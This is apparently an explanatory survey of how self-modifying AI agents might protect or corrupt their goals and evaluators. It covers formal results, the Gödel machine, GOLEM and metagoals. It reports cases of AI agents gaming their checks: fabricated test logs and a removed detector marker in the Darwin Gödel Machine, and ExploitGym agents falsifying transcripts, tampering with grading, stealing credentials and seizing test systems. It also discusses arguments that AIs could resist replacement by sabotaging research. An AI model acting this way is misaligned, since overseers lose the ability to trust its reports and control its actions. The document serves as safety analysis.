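A hedonistic agent gains nothing by improving a past score, because the hedonistic value counts only future utility and the history in the model can only grow. A self-improvement loop, however, does act on stored scores. If an agent has passed 4 of 10 trials and someone rewrites the six failures as passes, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would count the false results toward that agent and all its ancestors, and would use more of its budget on that lineage.

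Different safeguards catch different kinds of tampering. Comparing the scoring formula with a saved copy reveals changes to the formula, but not falsified input logs. A second copy of old scores exposes later edits to the records, but it doesn't help if the scores were wrong when the loop first stored them.

### A missing signal in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's summary of a system it developed with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes two incidents of false evidence. In one, an agent produced a log that appeared to show unit tests running and passing, although it had never run them. The log became part of the agent's own context, and the agent later acted on the belief that its code had passed. Because the agent was misled by its own log, it seems more likely to have hallucinated the results than to have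 planned a deception, but the log would have misled a human reader too.

To get the system to fix this habit, the developers then built a score for honest tool use, based on special markers in the agent's output, and asked the system to raise it. Many of the resulting proposals addressed the problem, but some agents removed the markers, which their instructions explicitly forbade. The detector then had nothing to detect and reported success, and one of these agents received a perfect score.

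The agent left the detection function unchanged but altered the evidence that the function took as input. This well-known case of a self-modifying system defeating its evaluator therefore falls outside Theorem 14, even though the incentive argument explains why the score rose.

The developers noticed because the system records every change, which let them see what the agent had edited. They could not have noticed from the score alone, since a real solution would also have earned a perfect score.

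The incident doesn't establish why the agent made the edit. The language model may have proposed it to defeat the detector, or it may have treated the markers as clutter and lost track of the instruction. The loop rewards the edit equally in both cases, so the score can't distinguish the two explanations, and neither can the edit history, which shows only what changed.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

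The most extensive case took place during ordinary testing, not in a self-improvement loop. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

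METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

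Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark accepts. They held off submitting them because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the cheat would have worked. The agents instead spent days replacing the test programs with easier ones, falsifying their transcripts and interfering with the grading process.

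Up to 13 July the agents had limited success. METR found falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications it saw were small, obvious trials, and it cautions that more skilful ones would have been harder to find. It saw no agent remove an earlier entry from its transcript, and no general way of getting past the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible if those logs accurately recorded outputs that the agents had already falsified.

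On 19 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, an agent took control of its assigned live test environment and then of the connections through which other agents reached the test. Earlier that day, agents had stolen access tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the company's secrets storage. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that the activity had targeted automated evaluation systems but had not affected the records those systems reviewed. An agent can take control of an evaluator without obtaining a false score, and the published accounts document the takeover more clearly than they document false scores.

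Security monitoring revealed the activity, not anything odd in the scores. Staff traced a first alert, on 27 June, to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity. The agents took over the test connections at about 17:00, and staff began shutting down the runs at 17:37. The company has since concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

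Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said the models were after the test solutions. By late August, the explanation was that they wanted to hide a cheat from a check that would never take place. METR reached a similar view from the agents' written reasoning, in which learning how the scorer worked seemed to matter more than stealing answers. When agents discussed falsifying transcripts, their aim was to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

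That is better evidence about motive than an edit history can provide, but it has gaps. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it says those agents are often unreliable. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, so its findings about motive don't carry over to the takeover on 19 July, when one of the two groups of active agents ran on a different internal model. OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", but Insurance Journal notes that the company did not answer when asked whether that meant there had been some.

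The agents were trying to pass under a rule they thought was stricter than it was, not to replace their own goals with ones that were easier to satisfy. So the incident also doesn't show that they were hedonistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

### Effects that outlast the test

When a system is trained on its scores, it can learn to repeat tricks that score well. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that one agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing it, had gained access to the hidden original and copied it. The agent received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. This general kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version histories. Training therefore created an incentive to cheat, even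 though nobody had given the model an explicit utility function to maximise.

Repairing the evaluator may not remove what the system learned from it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with the *Hyperagents* system in which Roesner and Kohno, rather than the agent, corrupted the benchmark. Some of the tasks required, or at least rewarded, skipping a security check on web connections, and the part of the system that proposes modifications added a standing instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark.

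## Agents that judge changes by their present goals

A hedonistic agent resets its own scoring because it evaluates the result with the new utility function. If it evaluated every possible future with its present function instead, the reset would look like abandoning its goal. Several researchers have therefore concluded that a well-built agent will protect its utility function, even when it can change it.

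### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the best-known version of this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicts that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and protect the systems that measure their utility from corruption. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

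In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) reasons that a change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does from then on. A better algorithm keeps helping the agent, while a change that subtly alters its goals keeps doing harm, as judged by its present goals. His example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The altered agent might do very well by its new goal, but the agent deciding whether to accept the change still loves books and would judge the change a disaster.

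Omohundro also expects such an agent to state its goals explicitly. If the goals are only implicit in an algorithm, later versions may misread them when modifying themselves. He thinks the goals will take the form of a utility function, because an agent without one can waste resources by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and never end up better off. An agent that inspects its own design would want to remove flaws like this.

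*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the argument, identifies the move to a utility function as a key assumption. Omohundro also cites the many people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, and the paper objects that people who don't want to should count as evidence against it.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard objects to the word "drives". An agent that maximises expected utility has a utility function, a model of its environment and the actions that follow from them, but no separate motive to protect itself. Whether it protects its utility function depends on whether doing so raises expected utility, which one can try to prove.

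### A proof that one safe policy exists

Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Proposition 4) that, under certain assumptions, at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. No policy has higher expected utility than an optimal one, and Hibbard's agent modifies itself only if the change strictly increases expected utility, so it keeps the policy it has.

The proposition doesn't determine which policy an agent will pick when several are tied for optimal. Everitt and colleagues point out that it holds even for agents that fail to foresee what a self-modification will do to them. Such an agent has an optimal policy that keeps it intact, but it also has optimal policies that ruin it, and it rates them all equally. To get a guarantee that covers every optimal policy, Everitt and colleagues had to specify what the agent must foresee.

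### Whose utility function, and whose policy

To value an action, an agent needs a utility function to judge the resulting future and a prediction of how it will behave in that future. An *ignorant agent* uses its present utility function and predicts that its present policy $\pi$ will go on choosing its actions:

$$Q^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\right].$$

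A *realistic agent* also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the policy its action installs, $\pi_{\text{next}}$, will choose the next action:

$$Q^{\text{re}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{\text{next}}}(hae)\,\right].$$

In both formulas, $u$ is the function the agent has at the moment of decision, and it stays the same however far ahead the agent looks. The hedonistic formula has $u_{\text{next}}$ in its place. Everitt and colleagues compare the three agents as follows:

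| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | Survival agent |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Self-damage |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Discourages it | Resists modification |

The hedonistic row has "either" because Theorem 14 holds whichever policy the agent expects to follow. For the other two agents, a new utility function matters only through its effect on their behaviour, so they can treat changing it as a kind of policy change. The same theorems therefore cover both.

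### Theorem 15: the ignorant agent is indifferent

If two policies make the same moves in the world but install different successors at one point, they have the same ignorant value by Theorem 15. Their present utility and the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next are the same because both depend only on moves and observations. The predicted future is also the same because the formula fills it with the present policy's moves, not the successor's.

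Suppose the chess program of Everitt and colleagues could attach its reset command to an ordinary move. With a discount factor of 0.9 and honest play earning 0.6 per step, an ignorant program values the move at 6 with or without the command. If the program would earn only 0.1 per step after the reset, as measured by its present utility function, the move with the command attached is actually worth $0.6+0.9\times 1=1.5$. The program's calculation omits this loss of 4.5, so whether it resets itself depends on how it breaks ties.

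Everitt and colleagues associate this mistake with designs that treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. They mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would account for the lost time but expect to drive as well as before. "Ignorant" describes the formula the agent uses to choose its actions, which can leave out self-modification even if the agent has an accurate model of it.

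Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. A program that learns from its games will respond differently to the same position next month, but one policy can describe both responses.

### Theorem 16: the realistic agent makes only harmless changes

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the expected total of its original utility function, with the effects of self-modification correctly predicted. A realistic agent maximises that quantity, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". The claim that its successors perform as well, even after several modifications, still needs proof.

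Let $\pi_1$ be the original policy, $\pi_t$ the policy in force at step $t$, and $Q_1^{\text{re}}$ the realistic value judged by the original utility function. Theorem 16 states that if $\pi_1$ is optimal, then at every history $h$ the agent reaches,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

The current policy always picks an action that is as good, by the original standard, as the one the original policy would have picked.

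The proof is by induction. It first shows that past modifications don't affect how well an agent can do in the future. At least one optimal policy never modifies itself and ignores any record of earlier modifications, and every other optimal policy must have the same value.

The first action is optimal because the theorem assumes an optimal original policy. Now suppose that the action at step $t$, which consists of a move and a successor policy, is also optimal. If the successor would act badly after some observation, an alternative action could make the same move but install the original policy. Both actions give the same immediate utility and the same probability of each observation. The original policy would do better than the successor after the observation that exposes the flaw, and at least as well after every other observation. The alternative would therefore have a higher expected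 value, contradicting the assumption that the action at step $t$ is optimal. So the successor has no such flaw, its next action is optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the following step.

Suppose the opponent plays a common reply with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. The original policy is worth 6 after either reply. A candidate successor is worth 6 after the common reply but only 4 after the rare one. With a one-step discount factor of 0.9, the original policy is worth $0.9\times 6=5.4$ and the candidate $0.9\times(0.9\times 6+0.1\times 4)=5.22$. The agent doesn't install the candidate because doing so would lose 0.18. The model gives every observation a positive probability. Without this assumption, the agent could install a candidate with a flaw that appears only after an impossible observation, since the flaw would not lower the candidate's expected value.

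The agent may still modify itself when the change does not reduce utility under its original function. Everitt and colleagues regard this as an advantage over a utility function that penalises all self-modification, because a penalty would also block useful changes, such as a rewrite that saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially the same.

The hedonistic chess program compared 10 with 6 and reset its function. A realistic program instead uses its original function to judge the play that would follow a reset. That play scores 1 and honest play scores 6, so the program doesn't reset its function. It can predict that its future self would give every move the maximum score, but it doesn't count those scores because they would come from a function it doesn't have yet.

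### What the proof takes for granted

The model assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. It is a large step for current systems, because nobody can reliably predict how retraining a neural network will change its behaviour. If an agent checks each change carefully but still has a 1% chance each time of missing a shift in its goals, the chance of at least one such shift after 200 independent changes is 87%. Later versions won't necessarily repair the shift, because a realistic agent judges changes by the utility function it has at the time, so it will protect its new goal as carefully as it protected the old one.

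The theorem also requires the original policy to be optimal, so it doesn't cover self-improvement in the usual sense. An optimal agent can't gain from changing its policy, and the systems people want to improve are far from optimal. A realistic agent with a mediocre policy can still apply the same rule. If it could give up one step's utility to raise its utility on each later step from 0.6 to 0.7, the change would be worth $0.9\times 7=6.3$, more than the 6 its current policy is worth, so it should accept. But the induction no longer guarantees that the new policy will choose well at the next step.

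Designers often make a learning agent explore by trying unpromising actions now and then, in case its model of the world is wrong. Exploring usually lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent that maximises expected utility may also modify itself to never explore.

Theorem 16 also assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable for a chess server that receives only moves, but it fails once other agents can inspect the program and respond to it. The environment may even change the program, whereas the theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents in environments that can read and write the agent's code, where an agent must also account for its own death.

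It also covers only the path the agent takes. A successor policy may respond terribly to positions that could arise only after a move the agent would never make. If the chess program never sacrifices its queen on move three, its successor could play nonsense after that sacrifice without any loss of expected utility. This never matters in the model, but in practice a glitch might submit the wrong move, or a tester might load the position directly.

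A realistic agent protects its utility function but may still falsify the function's input. A realistic chess program that values only its reward would decline the reset but would still fake the reward if it could. Omohundro describes the same weakness in a chess robot built to maximise an internal register of games won, because the robot can increment the register without winning. He proposes defining utility by what should happen in the world. This helps only if the agent knows enough about the world to tell a real win from a reported one.

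### When changing the function pays

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his argument. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored function has the value zero. A function might take up so much storage that it is worth deleting rarely used parts. Or an agent might deter attackers by visibly adding a desire for revenge to its function, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman.

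Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the revenge case into a general objection in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's or greater, to change its utility function when doing so would better serve its old one. This will usually require that the AGI cares how other agents treat it and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

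Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes serve its present utility function better by changing the function than by changing only its behaviour, because others may respond to the function itself. In their example, an AGI wants Alice to play "Nice" and promises her a reward afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that Nice is worth 10 to the AGI, Mean is worth 2, and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI gets 10 if it keeps the reward and 7 if it gives it to her. Alice foresees that it will keep the reward, so she plays Mean and the AGI gets 2. Now suppose the AGI visibly adds a penalty of 5 to its utility function for breaking its word. It then gets 7 if it gives the reward and 5 if it doesn't, so Alice can trust the promise and play Nice. The AGI also ends up with 7 by its old function, which is 5 more than it got without the change.

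The example refutes the prediction that a capable agent will always keep its utility function, but it doesn't refute the realistic way of judging changes, because the agent used its old function to approve this one. Theorem 16 doesn't apply, because it assumes that observations don't depend on the modification, and Alice's response does. The agent wouldn't always want to become honest, either. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that must defend a castle which is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AGI can't lie, the attacker infers from its silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker stays uncertain and only raids the fields, which may be better on average.

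A series of such changes can go badly wrong even though the agent had good reason for each one. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to both products. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now judges by the shared function, under which war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 150, so it gives in. Under its original function, war would have been worth 40 and giving in zero, the worst possible result.

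Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its utility function, it could add a heavy penalty for any later change that would make it worse off by the standard of the original. This resembles keeping an old evaluator in use alongside a new one. The safeguard has to be compatible with the agent's reason for changing, since partners will trust the agent less if its old function has left it an easy way to abandon the new one.

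How much an agent would change its goals depends on how powerful the other agents are. An agent far more powerful than any other has little reason to change its goals to get a better deal from them. But if many agents are equally matched and falling slightly behind means destruction, each may have to value being a good ally or a frightening enemy slightly more than the others do. This competition may continue until almost nothing remains of each agent's original goal.

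These cases are hypothetical, have no experimental support, and require an agent that can prove what its utility function is. Current LLM agents have no explicit utility function to show. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent would usually prefer to fake the change, or to hide a mechanism that later restores its old goal. Other agents would know this and trust the apparent change less, which reduces the benefit of a sincere change.

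An agent may also lose its goal without any bargaining. Miller and colleagues mention one that wants to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. Häggström (2018) examines a related problem from physics as one of four lines of criticism in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. In such cases, keeping the present goal no longer determines what the agent should do.

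### When an agent cannot check its successor

Omohundro thought agents would deliberate carefully before modifying themselves but would still do it. He expected them to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the same concern for present goals but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If an agent cannot verify that a more capable successor will share its goals, it has the same reason to fear that successor as people have to fear a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

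Giving the successor the same training objective won't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a system that makes paperclips trains a stronger one with a copy of its own objective. If the objective credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. If they share a single count of all clips, the successor may still learn a different goal, because training can instil any goal that correlated with reward. The first system may have come to value bending metal into clips, while the successor may discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting. The successor would then score higher on the training objective while failing to pursue the first system's actual goal.

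Experiments have produced this kind of mismatch on a small scale. Salib cites an agent that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual environment with more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. To pass on such a learned goal, an agent would first have to find it among billions of parameters, which Salib considers about as hard for an AI as for its human designers.

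Salib also considers less drastic ways for an agent to improve itself. It might make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy would compete with it. The agent might instead run its program unchanged on faster hardware. Salib thinks this carries less risk, though running much faster could still change what the agent values.

Whether an agent holds back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects agents to recognise the danger first and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AI capabilities have kept rising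 quickly since he wrote, but this is weak evidence against him, because people have decided to build each new generation, and he warned that they might push past the plateau themselves.

A harder problem for his argument is that a realistic agent doesn't need certainty before it accepts a change. It needs good enough odds. Let $S$ be the value of staying as it is, $G$ the value of a successor that shares its goals and $L$ the value of one that doesn't, all by its present utility function. If $p$ is the probability that the successor shares its goals, the agent should go ahead when

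$$p>\frac{S-L}{G-L}.$$

Suppose honest play is worth 6 to the agent, a loyal and stronger successor is worth 9, and a disloyal one is worth 1. The agent should then accept the change only if the successor has more than a 62.5% chance of being loyal. If people will soon replace the agent with a newer model anyway, refusing might be worth only 3, which lowers the threshold to 25%. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, but takes this as a further reason for AIs to obstruct human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. An agent that refuses to improve itself is therefore not necessarily safe.

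Robeyns and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, studied coding agents that edited themselves as the loop required. Their behavior is little evidence about Salib's prediction, even if such agents have goals to protect, because the agents did not change the underlying model's weights. The dangers he describes arise most clearly when a system retrains itself or trains a successor.

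## Designs that build goal preservation in

Real systems lack the realistic agent's perfect knowledge of what each self-modification will do, so a designer who wants to preserve goals needs a substitute for it. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. GOLEM, a design from 2014, estimates the results of a change and prevents the system from modifying the evaluator. "Metagoals", which are goals about how goals may change, can work without any unchangeable parts. A decision support system lets people study a design in simulation before building it.

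| Design | Fixed | May change | Who checks a change | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Hardware, clock and inputs | All software, including the utility function | The machine's own proof search | True and consistent axioms |
| GOLEM | Goal evaluator, tester and controlling program | The programs that search, predict and act | The controlling program | A sound evaluator, good estimates and untouched hardware |
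| Metagoals | Nothing, in the most flexible version | Goals, metagoals and the measure of change | The system itself | Stabilising pressure that outweighs disturbances |
| Decision support system | The design, during a simulation | The design, between simulations | Human designers | An adequate model and designers who notice the danger |

### The Gödel machine: proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes a computer whose initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a rewrite of the software would be useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula that refers to itself, because its proofs can be about the program that produces them.

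The machine can reason about itself because its software contains axioms, statements it accepts without proof. They describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the cost of each computation. They also state the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s,\mathrm{Env})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,\mathrm{Env}\right].$$

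Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $\mathrm{Env}$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward input at time $\tau$ and $T$ the end of the machine's life. The distribution $\mu$ describes how the environment responds. The machine may know only that $\mu$ belongs to some set of possible distributions. A designer could choose a different function, such as one that rewards good worst-case performance.

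The proof search runs small programs that write proofs line by line. They can add a line only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so an invalid step can't enter a proof. Simpler programs get more time. In phase $i$, the search runs every program $w$ whose assigned probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^iP(w)$ steps. If the programming language has eight instructions, a program of three instructions has a probability of 1/512. It gets 1 step in phase 9, 8 steps in phase 12 and 2,048 steps in phase 20.

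These programs also put together candidate rewrites. The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved the *target theorem*:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1)>u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching both take time. A proof only needs to establish which utility is higher, not the exact value of either. It may be easy to show, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

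If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present software, which continues to search for better rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would yield a utility of 105, and waiting for a better one would yield 108 after subtracting the utility lost to the extra search. The rewrite may improve on the present program, but the target theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber proves the general result (Theorem 4.1) that every rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for another. He calls such rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal relative to the given utility function, axioms and initial proof search.

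An accepted rewrite can change everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. It can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. The utility function is protected by the requirement that a rewrite be provably useful according to the *present* function. Switching to a bogus function that assigns huge rewards would fail this test. The machine therefore judges changes as a realistic agent does, but it relies on proof instead of perfect foresight. The proof must also account for later rewrites, since the value of the first one depends partly on what it leads to.

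In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber argues that leaving all the software open to change is an advantage. Two earlier theoretical systems by Marcus Hutter use theorem provers that cannot modify themselves, so they can never remove their constant slowdowns, which are typically more than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine could replace its own prover if it proved that a faster one was better.

The guarantee can fail in two ways even if every proof is valid. First, an axiom may be false, in which case a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. Second, the machine may fake its evidence. If it values total reward, it has the same incentive to fake reward as the realistic chess program, once it can prove that doing so would increase the total. The hardware stops the software from writing to its own inputs, but not from acting on whatever sends them.

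A further difficulty arises when a successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose a parent agent and its successor both reason in the same formal theory $T$ and act only on what $T$ proves to be good. The parent can't foresee every move the successor will make, so it wants a general assurance that any move $T$ proves good really is good. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "sacrificing the queen on move three is good", and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The assurance for this move is $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. But by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this implication only if it can also prove $\varphi$. A parent with such an assurance for every move could therefore prove that every move is good, even the terrible ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The parent can safely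 trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but each later successor then needs a weaker theory still, so a chain that starts with ten levels of strength runs out after ten steps. The obstacle matters for the most interesting changes in self-improvement, where the successor will work out things that the parent has not. It doesn't affect rewrites whose behaviour the parent can verify directly, such as a faster sorting routine that always gives the same output.

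### GOLEM: a fixed evaluator and estimated consequences

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) relies on prediction rather than proof. Goertzel (2014) presents it as a structure that a developer could wrap around many different AI systems. It aims at *steadfastness*, meaning that over a long period the system should either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting altogether, so shutting down because it can't continue safely counts as a success.

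The components appear in an earlier blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010). The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. The Goal Evaluator plays the parent:

| Component | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Rates how well each possible future meets the goal | No |
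| Historical Repository | Stores past states, actions and observations | No replacement planned, but it gains new records |
| Tester | Rates predictors by how well they would have done in the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Chooses the three programs below and divides resources among the searches for them | No |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely an operating program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
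| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given measure | Yes |
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Yes |

Suppose the repository holds records of 1,000 days. The Searcher finds a new candidate for the Predictor. The Tester gives the candidate the first 800 days and compares its forecasts with what happened on the other 200. If the candidate forecasts better than the current Predictor, the Metaprogram installs it. The system can now also look for a better Operating Program. The Predictor estimates which futures each candidate would lead to, the Goal Evaluator rates those futures, and the Metaprogram picks the candidate with the highest expected rating. The Metaprogram also replaces the Searcher if, according to the Predictor, another one finds better programs.

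For example, suppose the current Operating Program is certain to lead to a future rated 0.60. The Predictor gives a candidate a 70% chance of leading to a future rated 0.9 and a 30% chance of one rated 0.1. The candidate's expected rating is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, so the Metaprogram installs it. But if the true chance of the good future is only 60%, the expected rating is 0.58, and the change is a mistake caused by the wrong probability, even though the Metaprogram followed its rule correctly.

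Goertzel's argument that the goals survive depends on making the architecture's survival part of the goal. The Goal Evaluator rates the system's internal state as well as its environment, and gives lower ratings to futures in which the architecture is gone. An Operating Program that would probably damage the evaluator or the Metaprogram therefore gets a low expected rating, and the Metaprogram does not select it. As long as the architecture remains in place, the same evaluator judges the next change. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove this if the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. The 2010 post mentions a partly finished proof, and the 2014 paper offers an "informal but careful argument".

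Including the architecture in the goal helps only if the architecture has enough weight. Suppose the evaluator gives the architecture a weight of 20% and the system's task 80%. A program that raises task performance from 0.5 to 0.9 but destroys the architecture would raise the total from 0.60 to 0.72, and the Metaprogram would choose it. With equal weights, the total would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. Since the Metaprogram works with expected ratings, it may still accept a small risk to the architecture in return for a large gain.

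The test against past data also has a limit, because the repository contains a lot of information about programs like those the system has already run and very little about radically different ones. A Predictor may have an excellent record and still be wrong about the first program that could damage the architecture. GOLEM is supposed to allow radical improvement, so it will have to rely on predictions about such programs.

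Tim Tyler, commenting on the blog post, said that the first thing to prove about such a system was that it wouldn't wirehead itself. Goertzel replied that it could do so only by modifying its architecture or the Goal Evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would rule it out. This answer is reasonable for the criterion, particularly since the evaluator rates predicted futures and not a reward signal. But the Tester depends on the repository, and false records there could make a bad Predictor look reliable even if the parts that Goertzel lists as hard-wired don't change.

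Goertzel thought the evaluator's content was the harder problem. As the world changes, someone or something has to update the details of the goal while keeping to its spirit, which is very subjective. If another system of the same design supervises the updates, its evaluator needs a supervisor too (the Chinese grandparent), and the series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or fixed code. Goertzel suggested basing the evaluator on people's combined wishes. But a powerful AI would influence those wishes, so he expected such a system to eventually move away from the original human goals.

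### Metagoals: making changes of goal shrink

By December 2024 Goertzel no longer believed that fixed parts would work for systems at or above human level. Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe someone to change a fixed part. Having a second AI guard the first doesn't solve the problem either, unless the second AI's own motives are right.

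The proposed alternative is a *metagoal*, a goal about how the system may change its other goals. In the version for goal stability, each change of goal should be smaller than the one before. Let $G(t)$ be the system's goals at time $t$, $N$ a fixed interval, and $d$ a metric, meaning a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The metagoal is

$$d(G(t+N),G(t))<c\,d(G(t),G(t-N)),\qquad c<1.$$

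Suppose the goal is a single number, the weight from 0 to 100 that a coding agent gives to speed over accuracy. If the weight has just moved by 8 points and $c$ is one half, the next three changes must be less than 4, 2 and 1 points, and the limit keeps halving after that. All the changes, including the original 8 points, total less than $8/(1-0.5)=16$ points. With $c=0.9$, the limit on the total is 80 points, which is hardly a restriction on a scale of 0 to 100.

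Goertzel bases the argument on the contraction mapping theorem. A *contraction* is a rule $F$ that always brings two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

$$d(F(x),F(y))\le c\,d(x,y),\qquad c<1.$$

The theorem says that such a rule has exactly one fixed point, a point that it leaves unchanged, and that applying the rule again and again leads there from any start. (The space must have no "gaps", a condition that the ordinary number line meets.) Take the rule "halve the weight and add 30":

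| Applications of the rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 100 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Starting at 0 | 0 | 30 | 45 | 52.5 | 56.25 |
| Distance between them | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

Both sequences approach 60, because halving 60 and adding 30 gives 60 again. In Goertzel's application, the points are probability distributions over the system's states, including its goals, and $F$ describes how the distribution changes over a longer interval. At the fixed point, the system may still learn and act in unpredictable ways, but its overall pattern of behaviour stays the same.

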